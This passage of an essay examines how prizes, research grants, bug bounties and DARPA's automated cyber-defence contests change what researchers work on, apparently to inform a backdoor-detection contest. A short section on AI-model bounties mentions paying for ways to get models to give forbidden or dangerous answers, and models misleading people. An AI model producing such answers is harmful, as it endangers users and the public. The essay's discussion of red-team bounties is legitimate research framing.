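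They found that prizes attracted more entries and were associated with more patents, 8% more for each additional medal in one estimate. The effect on patent quality was clearest when the society followed its rotation. They also concluded that inventors switching from other machinery could not explain the increase, so the prizes seem to have produced additional work.

Medals had more effect than cash, even though the society gave out more than £1 million in prize money. Inventors spent about three times as much on development as they could win. A medal could help a manufacturer sell ploughs for years, which would justify much of that spending. Most AI safety researchers have nothing comparable to sell, but a security company might well use a prize in its advertising. Kudymowa and colleagues trusted the direction of the result but doubted that a modern sponsor could predict the size of the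 effect from farm machinery in Victorian England.

Cash paid directly to researchers can change their behaviour without improving the results. Some countries and universities pay scientists a bonus for publishing in leading journals. In *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan compared submissions to the journal *Science* from countries with different rewards. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but no matching increase in accepted papers. Scientists may have sent the journal papers that they would otherwise have sent elsewhere. A contest judge could face the same problem if a prize encourages researchers to submit work they already have. However, the bonuses reward publication on any subject, so the comparison doesn't show whether cash changes what people study.

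### A cautious verdict on large prizes

Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed much of this evidence and had medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation. They thought recognition prizes looked more promising than they had expected, but did not think the evidence supported using inducement prizes indiscriminately. They also doubted the value of very large cash rewards and advised sponsors to put more effort into prestige and publicity.

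The review relies heavily on Jin and colleagues and describes the growth after prizes as an effect of the prizes, a stronger claim than Jin and colleagues make. One reader listed more than a dozen economics papers on contests that the review had left out. Kudymowa and colleagues replied that most seemed theoretical and that they had focused on how prizes work in practice.

Its advice is also hard for a small sponsor to apply. The reviewers were mainly interested in inducement prizes of at least $100,000, more than twice the median purse that US agencies offered in 2016. A prize that size can attract press coverage and companies that want the publicity, but one of $10,000 or $20,000 probably can't.

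## What researchers say would move them

Grant and publication records show where scientists went but reveal little about why. Funders can also ask researchers what they want, which is cheaper than following careers for ten years and can cover offers that nobody has made yet. Researchers' answers suggest that most would rather extend their current work than start something new, and that they disagree a good deal about how much money matters.

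### What professors would do with a grant

For *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham surveyed professors at about 150 of the US universities with the most research funding. They emailed 131,672 people and analysed answers from 4,175, including 703 in engineering, mathematics and related fields. They asked each professor to imagine receiving a grant that they didn't have to compete for and could spend on any research they liked. Myers and Tham randomly varied the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

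| Change | Share of professors choosing it |
|---|---|
| Make current projects larger | 61% |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% |
| Work faster | 36% |
| Take on projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Make results more accurate or reliable | 17% |

Even with unrestricted funding, two-thirds of the professors did not rank moving away from their current work among their top two changes.

Myers and Tham estimate that a professor offered $100,000 was about five percentage points more likely to choose a new direction than one offered $2 million, although this difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that exploring a new idea costs little, while a large project on an unfamiliar subject needs specialised staff who are hard to find. If so, a small sum might be enough to get a professor to try a new direction. But even the smallest grant in the survey was larger than most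 prizes, and the professors did not have to win it.

The second part of the survey asked professors to trade money for time. A donor offers a grant of a stated size and length, or a second grant that lasts longer. The professor names the size at which the second grant would be just as attractive as the first. Myers and Tham assume that a grant of A dollars over D years is worth

A^γ × D^(1 − γ)

to a professor, where γ measures how much they care about money compared with time. The answers gave an average γ of about 0.77. A professor with $500,000 for three years would therefore give up about $42,000 for a fourth year. For the average grant in the survey, which was larger, the figure was $57,000, and it fell to $34,000 when Myers and Tham left out the tenth of professors who were most willing to trade.

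The professors cared much more about the size of a grant than its length, but a typical prize would add little to their budgets. On average they expected about $980,000 in research funds over the next five years, though a few very large laboratories pull that average up. A $50,000 prize would add about 5%. The professors worked 50 hours a week and spent 39% of that time, just under 20 hours, on research. If the database professor from the earlier example kept the same schedule, three months of full-time work on a contest entry would use up about six months of their research time.

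### What the freedom to publish is worth

A prize also competes with things researchers value besides money. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, estimated how much pay biologists give up for the freedom to publish. Better scientists tend to get job offers with both higher pay and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two, so Stern compared offers made to the same person.

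The sample included 66 biologists with 166 job offers, but only 123 offers had the information needed for the salary analysis. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than jobs that did not, or roughly $15,000 a year on an average offer of a little over $60,000. The difference disappeared when Stern compared offers across different people. Freedom to choose projects also seemed to come with lower pay. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 gave the best-paid job the top rank for this freedom.

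The 25% figure is less certain than it looks. More than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on about a dozen that did not. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when Stern left out academic jobs. And because the data are salaries that employers offered, they show the job market's discount for being allowed to publish, which some biologists may have thought too large.

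In *The Price of Silence*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Their later study, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), covered more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to look for jobs in industrial research would give it up without extra pay. People who thought they were good at research, or who had trained at leading universities, wanted more money to stop publishing.

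These results are compatible with Stern's, because an average discount can hide large differences between people. They also suggest that a prize's terms will affect who it appeals to. Letting contestants publish costs a sponsor very little, and a student who hopes to become a professor may value a publication more than the cash, while one heading for a company may not care about publishing at all. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry were more concerned about salary and less attached to academic science.

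What students want can also change during their training. Another study by Roach and Sauermann, reported by Inside Higher Ed, followed 854 doctoral students, 10% of them in computer science. Some lost interest in academic careers, and the researchers linked this to changes in what the students wanted from a job and how good they thought they were at research. A sponsor who surveys first-year students may therefore learn little about what would attract them three years later.

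### What bug hunters want

People who hunt for security bugs have already chosen work that resembles a contest, since they are paid only if they find something. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their decisions. They then had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors and interviewed 24.

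From the ratings, Akgul and colleagues calculated a weight π for each factor. The chance that a hunter considers factor j more important than factor k is

πⱼ / (πⱼ + πₖ).

The table gives their weights for the benefits of bug hunting and how often hunters would put money first, according to the formula.

| Benefit | Weight | Chance that money matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
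| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Making others more secure | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 94% |

Money ranked first among motives, just ahead of learning. Eight of the people interviewed said something else mattered more to them than money. One sometimes looked for companies that paid nothing, because flaws in their software were easier to find.

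The low rank of reputation surprised Akgul and colleagues, since earlier researchers had suggested that it might matter as much as money. Hunters may want a reputation mainly for its practical benefits. Nine interviewees said that companies do not take hunters without one seriously, and five said that it helped them get invitations to private bounty programmes. A hunter who wants those invitations to earn more could reasonably rate money highly and reputation low. Points on a bounty website also bring much less recognition than a Fields Medal, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that recognition can affect what scientists study.

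Hunters are interested in learning, but not necessarily in changing subject. When choosing a programme, they gave familiar technology a weight of 0.113 and the chance to learn unfamiliar technology a weight of 0.064. By the same formula, 64% would consider familiarity more important. Fifteen interviewees preferred technology they knew because they could find flaws in it more easily. Akgul and colleagues think that hunters start with what they know and learn new techniques along the way. A contest could therefore start with a task that resembles contestants' usual work, as the immunology contest did.

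Most hunters treated bounties as a sideline. About 80% of the 159 hunters spent less than 20 hours a week on them, and at least 90 earned less than $30,000 a year from them. Five people said in interviews that uncertainty kept them from hunting full-time. One thought they could earn more than $150,000 a year, but would have needed savings to cover the gaps between payments.

The hunters complained mainly about slow replies and disappointing decisions. Sixteen of the 24 had disagreed with a company's assessment of a flaw, and five suspected companies of using tricks to avoid paying. A prize sponsor could avoid some of this distrust by answering questions promptly and paying on time, which would probably cost less than noticeably increasing the prize money.

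### What scientists say changed their direction

In *Why researchers change direction*, Josie Coburn of the Research on Research Institute reports on her interviews with 21 biomedical researchers about how their work had changed between the grant and the publication. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents. Some described failed experiments that led somewhere unexpected, or collaborators who brought new data or skills. Several mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID-19.

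Many of those who changed direction said their funding had given them the freedom to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which go only to a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn concludes that funders who want to steer research will probably have to do more than target money at a problem. She suggests they tolerate failure, support collaboration and offer researchers more stable jobs.

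This may help explain why the scientists Myers studied wanted so much money to follow a funder's instructions. An inducement prize with a fixed target limits how far researchers can change direction. But a contest can lead to some of the chance meetings that Coburn's researchers valued, as the DARPA Grand Challenge seems to have done. Researchers may find new co-authors this way, and take up new subjects with them.

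But people's accounts of their own careers leave things out. A scientist who met a collaborator at a workshop may remember the meeting as luck and forget that a funder organised the workshop to bring their two fields together.

### Why stated motives can mislead

Scientists may understate how much they care about money, because curiosity sounds more admirable. None of these studies measured how common this is. Some respondents also have a reason to overstate how much money matters to them. A student asked for the lowest salary they would accept may name a higher figure, as they would when negotiating with an employer.

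Myers and Tham compared some respondents' reported salaries with public records. For about three-quarters of the professors they could check, the two figures were within 30% of each other. This suggests that most took the survey seriously, though people know their salary much better than they know what they would do with an imaginary grant.

A ranking of motives also doesn't show what would change someone's mind. Suppose a student truthfully ranks money far below interesting work, but finds encryption and backdoor detection equally interesting. A $1,000 prize could decide which one they choose. Another student might rank money first and ignore the same prize because a summer job pays $15,000. To predict a prize's effect, a sponsor needs to know how strongly people prefer their other options to the work it rewards.

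A bigger problem is that most surveys of a field reach only the people who joined it. Suppose 1,000 programmers could hunt for security flaws, and 200 of them love puzzles while the other 800 mainly want a steady income. If 100 of the puzzle lovers become hunters but only 10 of the others do, 91% of the hunters surveyed would be puzzle lovers. A sponsor might conclude that harder puzzles would attract more people, even though most of the programmers who haven't joined want a steady income.

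Akgul and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They recruited most of the 159 hunters by messaging people who had recently published a report of a flaw, so they probably missed people who wanted to take part but could not. The same kind of bias could make cash look more important than it is, because people who like uncertain cash rewards are more likely to become bug hunters than researchers who would rather have a grant.

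Some of the answers match what people do. Bug hunters said they preferred familiar technology, and the biomedical scientists in Myers's records mostly applied for grants close to their earlier work. Because the two groups are very different, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that it is harder to get people to change subject than to do more of what they already do.

The evidence on long grants is less consistent. Myers and Tham found no sign that a longer grant would make professors more likely to take up new subjects, though it made those with tenure more willing to take risks. But they also describe a study of leading biomedical scientists by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011). Those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose grants are longer, larger and less restrictive than NIH grants, were more likely to change direction. Professors may not foresee how they would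 use the extra freedom, or the difference may come from the size of the grants or the kind of scientist who gets them.

Myers and Tham's survey also included a small test of actual behaviour. They offered some professors entry into a lottery for a gift card, a say in which charities would receive a donation, or both. They also sent some professors one or two reminders. The incentives raised the response rate slightly, and the reminders raised it much more. Filling in a survey is far easier than changing research topic, but the result suggests that a sponsor should try sending a reminder before deciding that its prize is too small.

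A sponsor could learn more by surveying people outside the field about a specific offer. For example, it could write to 600 doctoral students in databases and programming languages and ask each one whether they would spend part of the summer on backdoor detection for a prize of $1,000, $10,000 or $50,000, with the amount chosen at random. It could then hold a contest with one of those prizes and see which of the students entered. If 60 had said they would enter for that amount and only six did, the sponsor would know to discount such answers when planning its next prize.

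## What bug bounties show about pay and effort

Companies that run bug bounties publish a price for each kind of security flaw and count the reports they receive. When a company changes its prices, economists can measure how the number of flaws people find changes, rather than asking people how they would respond. Most computing research doesn't produce comparable data, because salaries don't depend on what researchers discover, and a contest shows only the result of a single prize amount.

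Google publishes rules that list the products outsiders may test and the reward for each kind of flaw. Someone who finds a way to run their own code on one of Google's servers, for example, sends the company a report with the steps of the attack. A security engineer checks it and, if the problem is real, tells the team responsible for the product. A panel then sets the reward, and may pay less if the attack works only in unusual conditions. Most reports earn no reward. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

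Many smaller companies hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run their bounties. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that 27% of the people who hunt for flaws on HackerOne are full-time students. If two people find the same flaw, only the first to report it earns anything.

Economists use the elasticity of supply to measure how people respond to pay. It is the percentage change in the work supplied divided by the percentage change in pay. A 10% rise in pay produces 10% more work if the elasticity is 1, and 2% more if it is 0.2.

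### What Google got for higher rewards

In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the largest reward in its main bounty programme, from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for its least important products almost unchanged. It had barely changed the programme's rewards since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The data cover 957 flaws found by 487 people, with each flaw counted once however many people reported it. The paper also examines 367 flaws found by 199 people in two smaller Google programmes whose rewards had stayed about the same.

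The table shows how many confirmed flaws the main programme received in an average month. The figures for severe flaws are estimates based on their share of the total.

| Kind of flaw | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% |
| High or critical severity | 10.0 | 15.6 | 56% |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 | 5.7 | 278% |
| Flaws in the most sensitive products | 0.3 | 3.3 | 900% |

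The average payment per flaw rose from $1,507 to $4,175, an increase of 177%. The overall elasticity was therefore

36.6% / 177% = 0.21.

For flaws of high or critical severity, the elasticity was about 0.25. For the most sensitive products it was 7.2, because the number of flaws rose tenfold while the average payment slightly more than doubled. It was also above 1 for exceptionally good reports, although the data are compatible with a lower figure.

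With an elasticity of 0.2, doubling a reward produces about 20% more flaws. Suppose a company pays $1,500 each for 100 flaws a year, then raises the reward to $3,000 and receives 120. Its annual bill rises from $150,000 to $360,000, so the 20 additional flaws cost $10,500 each. Most of the increase goes to people who would have reported the first 100 flaws at the old price.

Google's figures give a similar result. Its monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. In its most sensitive products, each additional flaw cost about $17,600, close to the $16,600 Google paid on average for all such flaws. Google had received so few of these before it raised rewards that almost none of the extra money went to flaws people would have reported anyway. Likewise, a funder gets the best value from raising a reward when it currently receives very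 little of what it wants.

### How much of the increase the rewards caused

A rise of 13 flaws a month would rarely happen by chance, but the number might have been rising already. To check this, Wang and colleagues used regression discontinuity, fitting one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measuring the jump between them. The jump was also about 13 flaws a month, but the 95% range ran from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6, so the evidence that the rewards caused the overall increase is weak. Any effect may have been gradual, since a flaw can take months to find, but a test for faster growth after July was also inconclusive.

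The two comparison programmes received 11% more flaws after July 2024, although their posted rewards did not change. If the number of flaws sent to the main programme would have grown at the same rate without higher rewards, the higher rewards account for a rise of about 23% rather than 37%.

The total is harder to interpret because in October 2024 Google announced a separate bounty programme for Google Cloud, its computing service for businesses. Cloud had accounted for about 40% of the main programme's flaws. Wang and colleagues counted the two programmes together, but when they left out all Cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared. The announcement may have attracted people to Cloud regardless of the rewards. Google also gave a large grant to some of its best bug hunters that December, which took them away from ordinary bounty work on other products.

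The number of flaws reported in the most sensitive products rose even when Cloud is excluded, as did the number of exceptionally good reports. So there is stronger evidence that higher rewards changed which flaws people looked for than that they increased the total. But the numbers are small. Google received reports of about six flaws in its most sensitive products in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. The 95% range for their elasticity is 2.2 to 32.

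Google also redrew its product categories when it raised the rewards. The share of flaws in its ordinary products halved, even though the largest reward there rose from $31,337 to $75,000. Wang and colleagues think people turned to more valuable targets, but reviewers may also have put some similar flaws in a higher category than before. Relabelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because reviewers judge a report's quality separately from the product it concerns.

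The overall elasticity also depends on how one measures the change in pay. When the flaws people find are more serious, the average payment rises even if the posted rewards stay the same. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% with no change to those rewards. If the price of a typical flaw in the main programme had only doubled, the same 37% increase would imply an elasticity of 0.37, which is still well below 1.

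All six researchers list Google Research as an affiliation, and three of them also list a university. Google has some interest in showing that its spending worked, and outsiders cannot check the private data. The paper does include results that are awkward for the company, such as the finding that the overall increase disappears when Cloud is left out.

### Who found the additional flaws

The number of people submitting a first report each month did not clearly rise. Newcomers still found a larger share of the flaws than in the previous six months or in the second half of 2023, because a few were very productive. People who had taken part before the increase found fewer flaws in total, but more in the most sensitive products and more that earned top marks for quality. Wang and colleagues conclude that higher rewards redirected existing participants and attracted a few excellent new ones.

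Those newcomers were new only to Google's programme, and some may have hunted for flaws in other companies' software for years. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no other large programme changed its rewards much in this period, so Google may have drawn people away from its competitors, though the researchers could not measure this. If every company had tripled its rewards at the same time, each would probably have gained less.

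The total kept growing in 2025, but the most valuable kinds of flaw became less common later in the year, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones. By then other companies had raised their rewards and many bug hunters were using AI tools, so nobody can say how long the effect of Google's increase lasted.

### An earlier estimate from HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng had already estimated the elasticity from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020. They had more than 3,800 observations, each covering one company's programme for one month, and over 50,000 valid reports. They modelled the number of valid reports a month as

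reports = b × ln(average bounty) + other factors,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other factors include a company's industry, its revenue, the age of its programme and how long it took to fix flaws. In their main estimates, b was between 0.68 and 0.79. Doubling the bounty adds b × ln 2 reports, or about half a report a month. The median programme received four, so this is an increase of 12% to 14%. Dividing b by four gives an elasticity of 0.17 to 0.20, and Sridhar and Ng report a range of 0.1 to 0.2.

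This is close to Google's figure, but the method is weaker because HackerOne's companies did not all change their prices on a known date. A company that receives few reports may raise its rewards to attract more, which would make high rewards look ineffective. Sridhar and Ng corrected statistically for similar problems with repair times and the number of competing programmes, but not with the bounties themselves. They also lacked data on how serious the flaws were. A month in which people find one dangerous flaw will have a high average bounty and few reports. For that reason, they think the true elasticity is probably higher.

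Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes. The study's conclusion that a company can do well with small rewards would appeal to many of HackerOne's potential customers.

Sridhar and Ng's conclusion that bug hunters are "largely motivated by non-pecuniary factors" doesn't follow from the low elasticity, and the bug hunters whom Akgul and colleagues surveyed ranked money first. The elasticity measures how the number of flaws found responds to the reward, and that number may rise much less than the time people spend looking. Suppose doubling the reward makes everyone work twice as long, but the easy flaws are gone, so they find only 20% more. The elasticity would be 0.2 even though effort had doubled. A funder who mainly wants people to spend time on a subject might therefore get more from a higher reward than these estimates suggest.

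Flaws become harder to find as a programme gets older. Programmes at the 75th percentile for age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, a large gap when the median is four. A company that keeps its bounties at the same level will probably receive fewer valid reports each year unless it adds new software for people to test.

HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers care least about the size of a bounty because they want exposure, while the best hunters care more because they have other well-paid options. Google's results fit this account, since its higher rewards seem to have attracted a few very good people rather than many people.

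### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Google's data end in 2024, before AI tools made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. One of the best-documented cases since then is curl, free software for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and perhaps 30 billion other installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty programme on 31 January 2026.

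The curl bug bounty had worked well for several years. Stenberg (2026) explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that from April 2019 it paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. The share of reports that described a genuine flaw fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed the large number of worthless AI-written reports, and people who exaggerated minor problems and argued about them instead of helping to fix them.

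The fall in quality made judging much more expensive for the curl team, and the people who sent the reports paid none of that cost. When 15% of reports described real flaws, the team had to read about seven to find one, and at 5% it had to read 20. If each report takes an hour to check and a developer's time costs $100 an hour, the cost of finding each real flaw rises from about $700 to $2,000, which is well above the average bounty.

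Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the problem, but his own comparison suggests that it was not the only cause. Other free software projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had received about the same number of reports as before or slightly fewer. Some people had suggested charging a fee to submit a report, but he decided against it because international payments and refunds would have created more work, and a fee could have kept away people with genuine findings.

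Removing the reward had no clear effect at first. In a 4 February post quoted by LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg said that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Later that month, Stenberg wrote that the number of reports had fallen substantially, but curl had also moved from HackerOne to another reporting system, which may have discouraged some people from reporting. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

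Then the reports became better and more frequent. In *The pressure* (2026), a post from late May, Stenberg wrote that the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and that the quality was "way higher than ever before". When someone asked what curl had done to improve the quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Many reports still described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation rather than security flaws, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 11 April 2026.

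daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports that describe genuine flaws back at 15% to 16%. If that is right, curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of genuine flaws a month as in 2025, and paying nothing for them. Stenberg expected the release of 14 October 2026 to fix 22 security flaws.

AI tools improved around the time the bounty ended, so this case doesn't clearly show the effect of ending a bounty. Curl is also so widely used that finding a flaw in it may impress an employer or a customer. But the case suggests that making the work easier can matter far more than a reward of about $1,000. Curl now lacks people to check the reports and write the fixes, which took up almost all of Stenberg's working time in May. A donor who wanted to make curl safer would probably achieve more by paying another developer than by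 bringing back the bounty.

### Rules that keep people out

Other programmes kept their bounties and made reporting harder. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, list several changes:

- GitHub, which hosts software projects, began to require a working demonstration of every flaw.
- Immunefi limited new users to one report a day until they had earned a reward.
- Cantina asked for a deposit with each report, which it keeps if the report is spam.
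- Node.js stopped accepting reports from new users with no track record on HackerOne.

Most of these rules are hardest on newcomers, and they can also stop genuine reports. The security company GitGuardian said that reviewers had dismissed its reports of leaked private keys because it would not prove that the keys worked, which would have meant carrying out an attack.

Oyama and colleagues built a model of whether such rules help the company that pays the bounties. In simplified notation, its costs are

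D × B + bounties + β × E,

where B is the number of serious flaws that attackers find first, D is the damage each one does, E is the total effort of honest bug hunters, and β is the cost of reviewing the reports that one unit of effort generates. A stricter rule drives some hunters away, which lowers the bill for bounties and reviewing. But attackers don't submit reports, so the rule does not affect them, and with fewer honest rivals they find more flaws first.

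In the main example, a new rule reduces the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If reviewing is free (β = 0), the rule raises the company's costs from 13.1 to 14.3 units. If the cost of reviewing is higher (β = 0.4), the rule lowers them from 16.8 to 15.7. Costs stay the same when β is about 0.21. When each successful attack does more than three times as much damage, that threshold rises to 0.85, so the companies that attacks would hurt most are the least likely to benefit from a strict rule. In this example, a company that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the rule, because it could discourage reports more cheaply by paying less.

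Real companies cannot use these numbers as guidance, because Oyama and colleagues chose them for illustration and more realistic assumptions about attackers can reverse the result. More importantly, the model assumes that every report comes from honest searching, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which is keeping out spam.

Under the model, a rule has certainly helped if it saves more than D, the cost of a successful attack, for each valid report of a serious flaw that is lost. This practical test assumes the worst case, in which attackers exploit every serious flaw that honest hunters no longer report. If a successful attack costs $300,000 and a rule leads to two fewer such reports a year, the rule must save more than $600,000 a year to pass. A rule that fails the test may still be worthwhile, because attackers might not find every unreported flaw.

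Sponsors of research contests face a similar choice. They can reject bad entries faster if they ask for working code or a short summary, but each requirement adds work for people who are unsure whether to enter. Automatic tests are better when the task allows them. Stenberg said that curl had less trouble with proposed changes to its code than with security reports, because software could test the changes before anybody had to read them.

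### Bounties for flaws in AI models

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have introduced bounties for flaws in their AI systems. Some of these flaws are ordinary security problems in the software around a model. A bounty can also pay for ways to make the model itself misbehave, for example by giving dangerous instructions it is meant to refuse.

Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder for an AI model than for ordinary software. An engineer can usually repeat an attack on ordinary software and correct the code, and the company pays for the flaw once. A model might give a forbidden answer on one attempt in 50, and 100 different wordings might exploit the same weakness. A company that paid for each wording would soon receive near-identical reports, many of them written by AI. It could instead set a fixed test and pay for any new method that gets the model to answer, say, eight out of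 ten forbidden questions.

Bug bounties work for safeguards that either hold or fail, but not for open-ended questions such as why a model misleads people. The elasticities from Google and HackerOne don't measure how much research on such questions a higher reward would produce.

### Moving between targets and moving between fields

Bug bounties are good evidence that money can move attention from one target to another within a trade. When Google paid more for its most valuable flaws, people put more effort into finding them, and those who found them already knew how to attack software.

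Switching even between similar kinds of bug hunting may be difficult. Wang and colleagues checked whether people had moved between the main programme and the two comparison programmes. Only a handful had in either direction, and they found a negligible share of the flaws. The reward increase made no visible difference to switching. Specialists at Google thought that differences in the software made switching hard. The bug hunters were doing similar work for the same company and could have switched without changing jobs or giving up a publication record, so the database professor considering AI safety would have a much harder time.

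Neither study recorded what people worked on before they took up bug hunting, or what they would have done otherwise. A foundation therefore cannot use the elasticity of 0.2 to predict how many researchers would enter its backdoor contest if it doubled the prize. Bounties also pay for individual flaws, so a researcher who prevents a whole class of flaws has nothing to report. DARPA's security competitions have instead rewarded teams for building systems that find and repair flaws automatically.

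## Government competitions in cyber security

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funding agency, has held two competitions for machines that find and repair software flaws without human help. The prizes were worth millions of dollars, but contestants also received advance funding, free computing, practice software and a large audience, any of which might have attracted them. Two other competitions help to separate the effect of cash from the effects of these other benefits. The US standards agency NIST offers no prize money to the cryptographers who compete to design its encryption standards. Facebook's Internet Defense Prize offered cash for finished papers and little else.

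### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's first contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, ran from 2014 to 2016. It was based on "capture the flag", a game in which security experts search unfamiliar software for flaws, attack their rivals' copies and repair their own. In DARPA's version, computers played instead of people. The top three prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams* (2014).

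DARPA chose seven teams based on written proposals and paid part of their costs until the qualifying event in June 2015. All other teams entered at their own expense. DARPA (2015) reported that 104 teams registered, 28 reached the qualifying event and seven reached the final. Three of the finalists were funded teams. If all seven funded teams were among the 28, then 43% of them reached the final, compared with 19% of the others. But DARPA had presumably funded the teams that looked strongest, so the funding may explain little of the gap.

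The self-funded finalists included a professor and a postdoctoral researcher from the University of Idaho, four people at a technology incubator, and Shellphish, a group of graduate students in Santa Barbara. DARPA offered finalists $750,000 to prepare over the next 13 months, enough to run a typical professor's project for at least three years. Its accounts differ on who would get this money. In 2015 the agency promised it to every finalist, but DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) limited it to self-funded teams and kept the others on their contracts.

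DARPA also supplied resources that four people in an incubator would have struggled to build. It released DECREE, a free operating system whose small test programs run nowhere else, so researchers could study attacks safely. It held two practice rounds before the qualifying event and gave finalists an online arena with dummy opponents. The qualifying event used 131 programs with 590 known flaws, and at least one team repaired each flaw. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, cared less about the prize money than about convincing security researchers that automatic repair was achievable.

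A company called ForAllSecure won, and DARPA (2016) confirmed its victory after an audit. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that the company grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC*, ForAllSecure said it would use the $2 million to keep searching the world's software for flaws. DARPA's money may have sped up this work, but the group had chosen the subject before the competition.

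### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2023 DARPA announced a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) set out $29.5 million in prizes:

- $1 million each for up to seven small businesses, before the semifinal
- $2 million each for up to seven finalists, after the semifinal in August 2024
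- $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams in the final in August 2025

Less than a third of the money therefore depended on the final. To win the first $1 million, a business only had to describe the system it planned to build. Judges scored each plan on its feasibility, technical approach and arrangements for open-source release, according to DARPA's (2024) announcement of the seven winners. These prizes worked like grants, because DARPA paid them before anybody had tested a system. Teams on the open track got no such money and had to submit a five-page technical plan (DARPA, 2023).

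Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 42 entrants in *SoK*, the main study of the contest. CyberScoop, a news site, reports 90 teams, which may include some that registered but never submitted a system. The table lists the seven finalists in finishing order.

| Team | Background | $1 million before the semifinal? | Known link to the Cyber Grand Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | University and industry | No | None found |
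| Trail of Bits | Industry | Yes | Funded team in 2014 |
| Theori | Industry | No | A member was on the winning team in 2016 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | University | No | None found |
| Shellphish | University | Yes | Finalist |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | University | Yes | None found |
| Lacrosse | Industry | Yes | Its company, SIFT, was a funded team in 2014 |

Four of the seven businesses with advance money reached the final, compared with three of the other 35 entrants. As in the earlier contest, judges had already picked the seven as promising. The three finalists without advance money came first, third and fourth, so a team could do well without the first $1 million. By the final, every finalist had the $2 million from the semifinal.

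The potential winnings were large enough to pay for serious work. Divided among the 42 entrants, the purse, excluding advance payments, would have come to about $536,000 each, compared with about $1,200 each for a $50,000 purse. But even the winners did not earn a fortune. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), Team Atlanta's report on its system, lists 46 authors from Georgia Tech, two Korean universities and Samsung. Shared equally, the team's $6 million would be $130,000 each for up to two years of work, which is more than MIT's doctoral stipend but far less than an industry researcher's salary. Many of them probably already had salaries or stipends, and a contestant without an employer would have had to replace that income.

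Each finalist also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for using commercial AI models during the final. Kim and colleagues list further budgets for development and for three unscored practice rounds, which bring the total to about $525,000 per team. Much of this cost DARPA nothing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for development, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The organisers also persuaded Anthropic to let teams send its models more than four times as much text per minute as usual, which a university group could not have bought with a slightly larger prize.

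In the final, the systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal they had found 37% and repaired 25%. The contest does not explain all of this improvement, because the final used different software and rules, and commercial AI models had improved a good deal in the year between. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues count 25.

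### What the final rewarded

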